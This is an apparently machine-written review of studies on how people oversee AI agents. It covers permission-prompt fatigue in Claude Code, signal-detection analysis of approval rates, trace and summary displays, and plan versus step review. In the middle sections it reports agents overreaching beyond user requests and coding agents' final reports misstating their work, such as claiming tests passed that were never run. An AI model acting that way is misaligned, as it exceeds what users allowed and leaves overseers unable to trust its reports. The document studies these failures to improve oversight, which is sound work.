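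Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something," which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

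Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily make people more selective. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. The second group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). They had set most of their rules to "ask" and usually approved the actions they were asked about. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fatigue could still make people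 less selective when there are more prompts, but the result is evidence against the idea that reducing prompts is enough by itself.

Stakes could also explain some of the gap. A plan determines what the agent will do for the next hour, so correcting it early saves a lot of work, whereas most single commands matter very little. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 percent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. The testers had this kind of reason to be careful, but most still approved the command. People who have stopped reading requests won't notice the word "delete", so they can't adjust for the risk.

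Prompts are also harder to read than plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared how agents present requests and found that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information. Most prompts for a single command show only the raw command on one line, which may not reveal what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py," which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In the 290 reports of trouble with agents and files that the paper examined, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 and automatic approval to 80.

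Poor readability probably matters more in everyday use than it did in the experiment, where Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands. The experiment did not vary the wording or layout of the prompt, so it does not show how much a better prompt would help. The closest evidence is a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line displays of code changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to refuse such requests.

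Users reject many plans without having caught an error. In Anthropic's guide to these settings, *Choose a permission mode*, the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning," and it lets the user tell Claude what to change. A user may choose it only because they have thought of something better. Disagreement about approach is also common. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they step in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 54 percent because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, compared with 34 percent who step in over a risky command.

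So the 39 percent and the 3 percent measure different things. Much of the difference is probably because people really do disagree with some plans, while most commands are harmless. The experiment is much better evidence of approval fatigue, because everyone should have refused the planted command.

### What repeated approval costs

Anthropic reports no workload ratings from the testers, but people's accounts of using agents suggest that approving an agent's actions is tiring even when the agent saves work. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 83 percent said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both.

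Yan's first group spent about 142 seconds on its 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. At that pace, 100 prompts would take only 13 minutes but would interrupt the developer 100 times. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were also somewhat more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand (a correlation of 0.22), though the survey cannot show which came first.

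Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers is 67 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Reviewing finished code and judging a command before it runs seem to be separate habits. A command can also delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so a later code review would not reveal the damage.

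### Did testers lose sensitivity or raise their criterion?

A detection rate of 13.6 percent needs a false alarm rate beside it. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, but everyday users refuse 3 percent of prompts, and that can stand in for the missing figure. The signal detection formulas then give:

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

c = −½ [z(0.136) + z(0.03)] = −½ (−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5

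Based on these numbers, testers could tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones slightly better than chance, but they refused a command only when they were very suspicious of it.

The 3 percent comes from different people in different sessions, so these values are only illustrative. It also includes some refusals of commands that were bad, which are not false alarms. d′ would be about 1.2 with a false alarm rate of 1 percent and about 0.5 with a rate of 6 percent.

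The fall from 17 to 5 percent is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how the false alarm rate changed during the session. If testers refused 3 percent of ordinary commands throughout, they had become much worse at telling the two kinds of command apart. If they could still tell them apart as well as before but had become more reluctant to object, they would have refused only about 0.5 percent of ordinary commands by the end. If they read some prompts as well as before and approved the rest unread, refusals of both kinds would have fallen by the same proportion, leaving false alarms at about 0.9 percent.

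| | Dangerous commands refused | Ordinary commands refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if sensitivity fell | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if the criterion rose | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late, if people read fewer prompts | 5% | 0.9% | 0.72 | 2.01 |

In the second row, c rises too, even though it takes the same amount of suspicion to refuse an ordinary command. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between ordinary and dangerous commands, which moves when sensitivity falls.

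All three late rows fit the published result equally well. Distinguishing between them requires knowing how often the same testers refused ordinary prompts early and late, which the vendor could count if it kept the records. If people no longer read the prompts, making them clearer will not help, so the answer matters for design.

Yan's experiment measured hit and false-alarm rates in the same people. The 34 participants who judged every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and wrongly refused 5.9 percent of the actions the task required, giving a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. Some of their misses reflect disagreement about what counts as overreach, since 30 of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had requested. They blocked 68 percent of the other six overreaching actions.

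Approving actions one at a time can therefore work much better than it did for Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants had the advantage of seeing only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language. Seven of the 18 deserved a refusal, so people had plenty of reason to keep looking. A developer may see hundreds of raw commands before a bad one appears.

Anthropic tested the March version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. This suggests that the classifier's high detection rate does not come from blocking indiscriminately. The classifier also missed 17 percent of a small sample of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

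### Would people do better with their own code?

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6 percent average has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. But each person did only one trial, so the result cannot show whether about a seventh of the testers were reliably careful or all of them were careful about a seventh of the time. An employer could look for good overseers in the first case, but only a change to the job would help in the second.

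A more serious problem is that the testers risked little by approving a harmful command, because the code was not theirs and the environment existed only for the study. Salerno and colleagues found that 82 percent of practitioners are more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees said they pay less attention there. A tester who approved a destructive command may have known that it could not destroy anything important. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, which would have raised the detection rate.

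The testers' knowledge of code is also unclear. They are described as professional testers in Anthropic's text but as paid developers in the chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who rarely uses a command line may not recognize a dangerous command that would be obvious to a programmer.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, published the experiment to justify changing the default, and says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic also built the classifier, so the commands the company considered clearly dangerous may be the kinds the classifier was designed to block. That would make the classifier look better in the comparison, but it would not explain why people approved the commands.

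Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar habits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the risks does not seem to help, since the figure was 70 percent among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 percent among those who were not. Willison, a programmer who doubts some of Anthropic's other security claims, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real. None of this confirms that the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent applies to people protecting their own work, whose rate could be quite different. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

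### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic responds to the worry about artificial conditions with an analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Deleting rows from a production database is one example of harm at this level. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

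These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how readily each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automatic ones, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The published percentages would then give 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, which reverses the ranking. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differ this much, but without knowing those rates, readers cannot tell from this comparison which mode is safer overall.

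Users also chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic has encouraged. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The current guide lists auto mode as the starting mode for most interactive sessions but still recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will more often involve production databases, where a mistake does serious damage however carefully someone reads the prompt. Some harmful commands in manual sessions may also have run under a standing rule, without a prompt.

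Session length may have the opposite effect. Auto mode lets the agent run for longer without stopping, so an automatic session may contain more actions and more chances to do harm. A random sample of all sessions would solve the flagging problem. To separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the work, Anthropic would have to randomly assign the mode to people working on their own projects.

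## Checking a finished task from the agent's written record

A person who lets an agent work without approving each action can still check the result at the end, using the trace to see what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

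The agent was Magentic-UI, which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *Magentic-UI* (2025). It operates a web browser and runs code. Its trace shows a plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. The studies compared different arrangements of text and pictures, and none tested speech.

### An estimated ticket price

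In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so a wrong result was a joint failure of the person and the agent.

| Task | Wrong final results | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items as added, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section |
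| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a youth price that it could not find |

The aquarium question concerned two adults with children aged five and two who planned four visits in a year. The agent needed the price of a youth ticket, but failed to find one in six attempts and used an estimate. It then multiplied by four visits, added the adults' tickets and compared the total with the price of the passes. If the estimate was five dollars too low, the calculated saving from the passes was 20 dollars too low for each child who needed a ticket. A reader could not tell from the final dollar amount that it was based on an estimate.

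Three of the six people affected noticed the estimate but still did not reach the right answer. The other three missed the error and accepted a figure based on the estimate.

The question also left some details unspecified. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the agent to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and one who happened to be watching at the right moment. Sometimes people saw an error and accepted the result anyway. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough." If detection were measured only by the final verdict, this would count as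 a miss.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. This catches absurd results but not a wrong price that looks plausible. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Running three tasks at once probably also made checking harder, but no one did the tasks one at a time for comparison.

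Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, measured how much of a trace a reader needs. Two researchers spent about 20 hours labeling the steps in 96 traces from web agents. The average trace had 12 steps, of which only three helped to verify the answer. The others included loading home pages, failed clicks and abandoned searches. Someone who reads the whole trace therefore spends most of the time on steps that don't help with verification, and someone who skims can easily miss the few that do.

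### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

The obvious remedy is a summary, and the second study compared three kinds. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, a requirement might be the price for a five-year-old, and an assumption might be that the family lives out of state.

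Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given. They could always open the full trace. They saw two wrong answers and one right one with each kind of summary.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
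| Right answers accepted | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
| Approximate d′ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

People caught the most errors with the specification but also took the longest, about nine minutes for each wrong answer. Time does not explain all the differences, since people caught more errors with the citation summary than with the flowchart, and in less time. The times include thinking aloud.

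The last row gives d′, calculated with the signal detection formula after adding half a case to each count. By this measure, people told right answers from wrong ones equally well with the flowchart and the citation summary. With the citation summary they caught more errors but also objected to more right answers, as people would if they had a lower criterion for objecting. The specification's d′ is much higher, but a single false alarm would have cut it to about 1.6.

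Each summary also came with its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. Because nobody worked with the full trace alone, the study cannot show whether any summary was better than none.

Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. Some found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and one said they mainly had to check the whole record themselves. The specification's advantage may have come partly from this inconvenience, because participants went back to the full trace, where the errors were visible. The full trace came first on average when eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, but last when all 12 ranked them by preference.

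### Why a reasonable process is reassuring

Six of the 12 participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process.

This mistake is easy to make because an agent can have a good plan and carry it out badly. "Find the ticket prices, multiply by four and compare with the passes" is the right way to answer the aquarium question, even if the agent makes up the youth price. A flowchart shows the plan clearly but leaves out most of the execution. People can judge the plan quickly because they know how they would do the task, but to check the execution they have to open screenshots and read numbers. Unlike people who rely on automation without looking, these participants had checked the plan and correctly judged it to be sound.

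Supporting evidence could have the same effect. Four people who wrongly accepted a result justified it partly by saying that the display contained evidence. Some had not opened all the screenshots attached to a claim, and others believed they had checked thoroughly when they had not.

Agents' own summaries may be more misleading than the ones in this study, which the researchers wrote by hand. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the final reports from 5,851 real coding-agent sessions with the logs of what the agents had done. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, reports referred to about one action in eleven.

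When an agent had followed its plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to match the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). A report may therefore make disorderly work look orderly. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but according to the log it had only searched through the test files, not run them.

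A sparse report also doesn't indicate that something went wrong. The share of actions missing from reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not test human readers, so they measured what reports leave out but not how many errors people miss as a result.

Missing steps are especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI model's reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture and a short text. The researchers had removed an important step from some versions and added a contradiction or a made-up detail to others. People flagged an error in 39 percent of the versions with a missing step, 69 percent of those with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with a made-up detail. They also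 flagged an error in 15.5 percent of the versions that had none.

A missing step is harder to spot than a contradiction because it leaves nothing on the page to find. The tuna recipes that the agent never scrolled down to are a similar case. However, moral reasoning is quite different from a web search, and some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

People also flagged errors in 50 percent of texts with a hedged tone, but only 41 percent of those with a confident tone. These averages appear to include texts without errors, so a confident tone may have made readers more reluctant to flag errors rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

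### A redesigned display

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to highlighted text and screenshots in the trace.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the new display and four with a version of the original one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

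Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display (72.9 percent) and 37 of 48 with the new one (77.1 percent). The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came entirely from right answers, because participants rejected two of those with the old display and none with the new one.

The bigger differences were in speed and confidence. People caught errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the old one. But when they missed an error, they were also more confident in their verdict with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

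The paper expresses these differences as Hedges' g, which shows how large a difference is compared with the ordinary spread of the measurements:

g = (new average − old average) ÷ pooled standard deviation × small-sample correction

For the time taken to find errors:

g = (229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means people were faster with the new display. The same calculation gives 0.85 for confidence in missed errors. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

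With so few judgments, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, or roughly from 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower, so the data are compatible with no saving. For confidence in missed errors, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no increase to about two and a half points on the seven-point scale. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people noticeably worse at judging answers or much better.

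The speed result also compares only the errors people caught (13 with each display), and the confidence result compares only those they missed (11 with each). These groups were not random, so if people caught different errors with the two displays, some of the time difference could come from the errors themselves.

The confidence ratings are still worrying when set beside those for right answers:

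| Average confidence (1 to 7) | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the old display, people felt noticeably less sure when they missed an error. That doubt can prompt someone to look again or ask a colleague. With the new display, they felt about as sure when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one.

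The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a tick. If the agent had treated its estimate as the youth price, the aquarium checklist would have shown a tick beside it. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident." But the study did not compare the display with and without ticks, and the highlights and links could also have made people feel they had checked more thoroughly.

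People also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 concentrated on parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and four checked whether the screenshots matched the text, but they often missed errors elsewhere. Redoing a multiplication verifies the calculation and makes people more confident, but it doesn't show whether one of the numbers was a guess. Finding out whether the agent overlooked a better source is much harder, and every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough.

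Because participants could use the web, many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday life, where a row of ticks might influence them more.

### Evidence, explanations and workload

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a display that required no hand-made annotations. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to select the web pages an agent relied on, then opens them as live pages with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with ordinary links to the sources. Participants could consult the full trace in both conditions.

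On the tasks they got right, people took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with links, and they rated their effort lower with HANSEL (2.9 against 4.4 out of 7). When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right answer 68 percent of the time with HANSEL and 61 percent with links. This test was stricter than those in the Magentic-UI studies because people had to correct the error as well as notice it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but average confidence was higher with HANSEL (6.1 against 4.8 out of 7). Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected and accepted its answer.

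Better displays have had clearer benefits when people answer questions about an agent's record. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people records from a coding agent, as an ordinary terminal log or as a diagram of linked steps. They answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They got 95 percent right with the diagram and 76 percent with the log, and took less than half as long with the diagram. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a study with eight people, accuracy on similar questions rose from 80 to 93 percent with a better display.

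People who are asked where the error is already know there is one, but someone checking a finished task has to suspect an error first. These results therefore do not show that people would catch more errors unprompted. *ReTrace* (2025) instead asked people to judge whether answers were correct, and found accuracy of 89 to 94 percent with both plain and visualized reasoning. The items were so easy that a better display could raise accuracy only a little.

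Showing more of a model's reasoning does not reliably help people reject wrong answers either. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. The participants, in five groups of 25, judged four right and four wrong AI answers.

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Approximate d′ |
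|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People did about equally well with the full reasoning, which led them to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw the full reasoning, but also fewer right ones, which could be worthwhile where missing an error has serious consequences. Compared with the answer-only group, they accepted the same share of answers overall (57 percent), but more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.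 With about 100 wrong answers per group, though, the drop in wrong answers accepted is only about seven judgments.

Few of these experiments measured workload with the NASA-TLX, but Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured both workload and error detection in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. In their experiment, 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by an AI model. The workload score, from 0 to 20, is the average of four of the six NASA-TLX scales.

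| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (approximate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. People with the AI explanation caught far fewer errors, but their overall accuracy was not significantly lower because they accepted nearly all the correct answers. The paragraphs reduced workload just as much without this drop in errors caught. An interface can therefore make checking easier without making people miss more errors, at least if it shortens the search for evidence and lets the person judge whether the answer is correct.

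Irons and colleagues had instructed the model that wrote the explanations to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against the wrong ones anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. People in this group also could not open the article to check the answer themselves. Explanations from a model that was actually checking for errors might have worked much better.

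The effect also depended on how complex the answer was. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with all three kinds of support. For lists and summaries that drew on several parts of the article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. A short extract may be enough to confirm a place name, but it can easily omit an item that belongs in a list.

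## Stepping in while an agent is working

Someone who reads the record of a finished task may find a mistake too late to undo it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they have to judge what an agent does while it runs.

An overseer can step in on the plan before the agent starts, or on single steps as the agent carries it out, and the two approaches catch different errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one action. For example, a plan may reasonably include "Buy one annual ticket," but the agent can still enter the wrong start date. A person who approves each click has a chance to see the date, but may never ask whether the annual ticket was worth buying.

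### Four ways of overseeing a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent operates websites and programs as a person would, by clicking and typing. Designers can bring the overseer into its work in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts at risky steps only | A request when the agent reaches a step such as a payment | Approves or refuses that step |
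| Confirmation of every action | Each click or entry before it happens | Approves or refuses each one |
| Plan review with shared execution | The plan, then the agent at work | Edits the plan, then takes over or hands back control |
| Plan and steps combined | The plan, with the current action shown as part of it | Edits the plan and checks each action against it |

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person.

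Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as much once such an action was visible. No strategy was best on all the subjective ratings. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

A plan can prevent problems by settling open questions early. If the plan includes "one student ticket," the person can change it to an adult ticket before the agent opens the checkout page. But a written plan might also prevent problems even if nobody edits it, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that people found many errors in the plans.

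What matters most to the user is how many problems remain at the end:

share of tasks with an uncorrected problem = share with a problem × (1 − share of problems corrected)

Suppose a problem occurs in 80 of 100 purchases and people correct a quarter of them, leaving 60 uncorrected. If plan review reduces the number of problems from 80 to 60 and people still correct a quarter, 45 remain. Without plan review, people would have to correct about 44 percent of the problems to leave only 45.

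The benefit disappears if plan review removes only the problems that people would have corrected anyway. Suppose people corrected the 20 obvious problems among the original 80 but none of the other 60. Plan review that prevented only those 20 would reduce the number of problems by a quarter but still leave 60 uncorrected. It would also make people look worse at correction, because only the hard cases would be left. A comparison of oversight strategies therefore needs to count uncorrected problems as well as the problems that occur.

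Chen and colleagues' interviews and other qualitative data help explain why people did not correct more. Whether people intervened depended partly on their controls and partly on whether they could recognize that a risky moment required judgment. At the museum's checkout, for example, an agent might type the visitor's phone number into an optional field. The person sees this and has a stop button, but lets it pass because filling in forms is a normal part of buying a ticket. A message that the museum does not need the number might help, though a bigger stop button would not. The system can show that message only if it has already identified the entry as a possible problem.

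### Editing plans and checking steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment that separated the two levels of oversight. In it, 248 people recruited online used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

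The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended with a correct result:

| Task | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card debt (flawed plan) | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a television repair (flawed plan) | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Set and change alarms (correct plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book a return flight (correct plan) | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
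| Arrange a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The currency task and the trip show most clearly what each level can do. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. Checking the actions did not help, and only people who could split the step ever succeeded. The trip plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only people who could change the actions did noticeably better. Most people failed each task even with the right kind of control.

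On average, editing also made all three correct plans worse, and significantly fewer people ended up with the right alarms. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They had just completed a tutorial on editing, which may have encouraged them to look for something to change.

People were poor at recognizing flawed plans. Among those who could not edit the currency plan, 80 to 89 percent trusted it to produce the right outcome, although it never did. He and colleagues also count trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, which is less convincing because the agent completed that task correctly 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened. Being able to edit plans did not make people's trust more accurate overall, and made it less accurate for the alarms.

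Checking each action did not make people better at judging the outcome either. In the trip task, 38 percent of the people who could check and change every action judged correctly whether the result was right, compared with 37 percent of those who had no control over the plan or the actions. Some of the people who could change actions did fix the itinerary.

The three tasks that people rated riskiest in a pilot study were also the three with flawed plans, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of high stakes from the effect of a bad plan. If people trusted the flawed plans too much, they did so on the tasks where they had most reason to be careful. They might have been more or less careful with a flawed plan for a less risky task, such as setting an alarm.

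He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Today's agents would probably avoid many of these errors, such as leaving out one of two exchanges. The results for correct plans may stay relevant longer, since more capable agents will more often produce plans that don't need editing.

### Taking part in a spreadsheet

An agent's work in a spreadsheet is hard to oversee because a wrong formula can produce plausible numbers. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called Pista that works in Microsoft Excel and stops after each meaningful step. It shows the formula it used, the cells it read and changed, and its reasons. The person can ask questions, correct that one step, or try an alternative while keeping the original version.

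In an early trial, eight people found the agent wordy and disruptive when it stopped for every small operation, but had trouble checking its work when it put many operations into one step. Pista therefore stops only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps.

In the main study, 16 people did one task with Pista and one with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them. They found 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it. The success rates were almost the same, at 53 and 50 percent of the subtasks. The problem counts include some that the tool pointed out, and Sabouri and colleagues do not report a statistical test for them. Without knowing how many problems each session contained, we also cannot calculate a detection rate.

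Sabouri and colleagues conclude from participants' reports that people found errors they would have missed in a later review. Five participants said Pista had drawn their attention to discrepancies they would have overlooked, but they credited an editable list of requirements that the agent shows before it starts. Using that list is closer to reviewing a plan than to checking the agent's steps.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of timing, because people with Pista both saw the work earlier and saw formulas, explanations and highlighted cells that the other version did not display. A fairer test of timing would give both groups the same information, one group during the task and the other at the end. Without that test, the study is stronger evidence for showing people the formulas than for interrupting them.

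People understood the work better with Pista. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they made 4.38 relevant points on average, compared with 2.94 for the other version (p = 0.015). Their corrections were also less than half as long, because they could refer to one step without describing the whole task again. This understanding could help someone who has to defend the spreadsheet later, even if it did not lead to many more correct cells.

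Taking part also made people trust the agent more, which could make them less careful. One participant said that with Pista they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough."

### Plans and tests as stand-ins for the work

Few professional developers seem to watch their agents closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. These developers set limits for the agent in advance, worked out plans with it and reviewed the finished code, but rarely monitored it while it worked. If they looked at its reasoning at all, they usually skimmed it.

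Their reasons were mostly practical. Many divided their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, so they preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Developers relied instead on shortcuts. Several assumed the agent would follow its plan, and judged the work by judging the plan. This is risky because agents depart from their plans, and their final reports can hide these departures, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found.

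Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, but tests cover only what somebody thought to check. Some participants knew this and insisted that people take full responsibility for the tests. Others were also stricter about the code, and one who worked on a large shared system read and approved every line.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 were experienced programmers with generous access to agents. The interviews therefore show that skilled people use these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are. In the larger survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8 percent of respondents said they review an agent's changes step by step. One person Salerno's team interviewed described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver.

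### Errors that pass the tests

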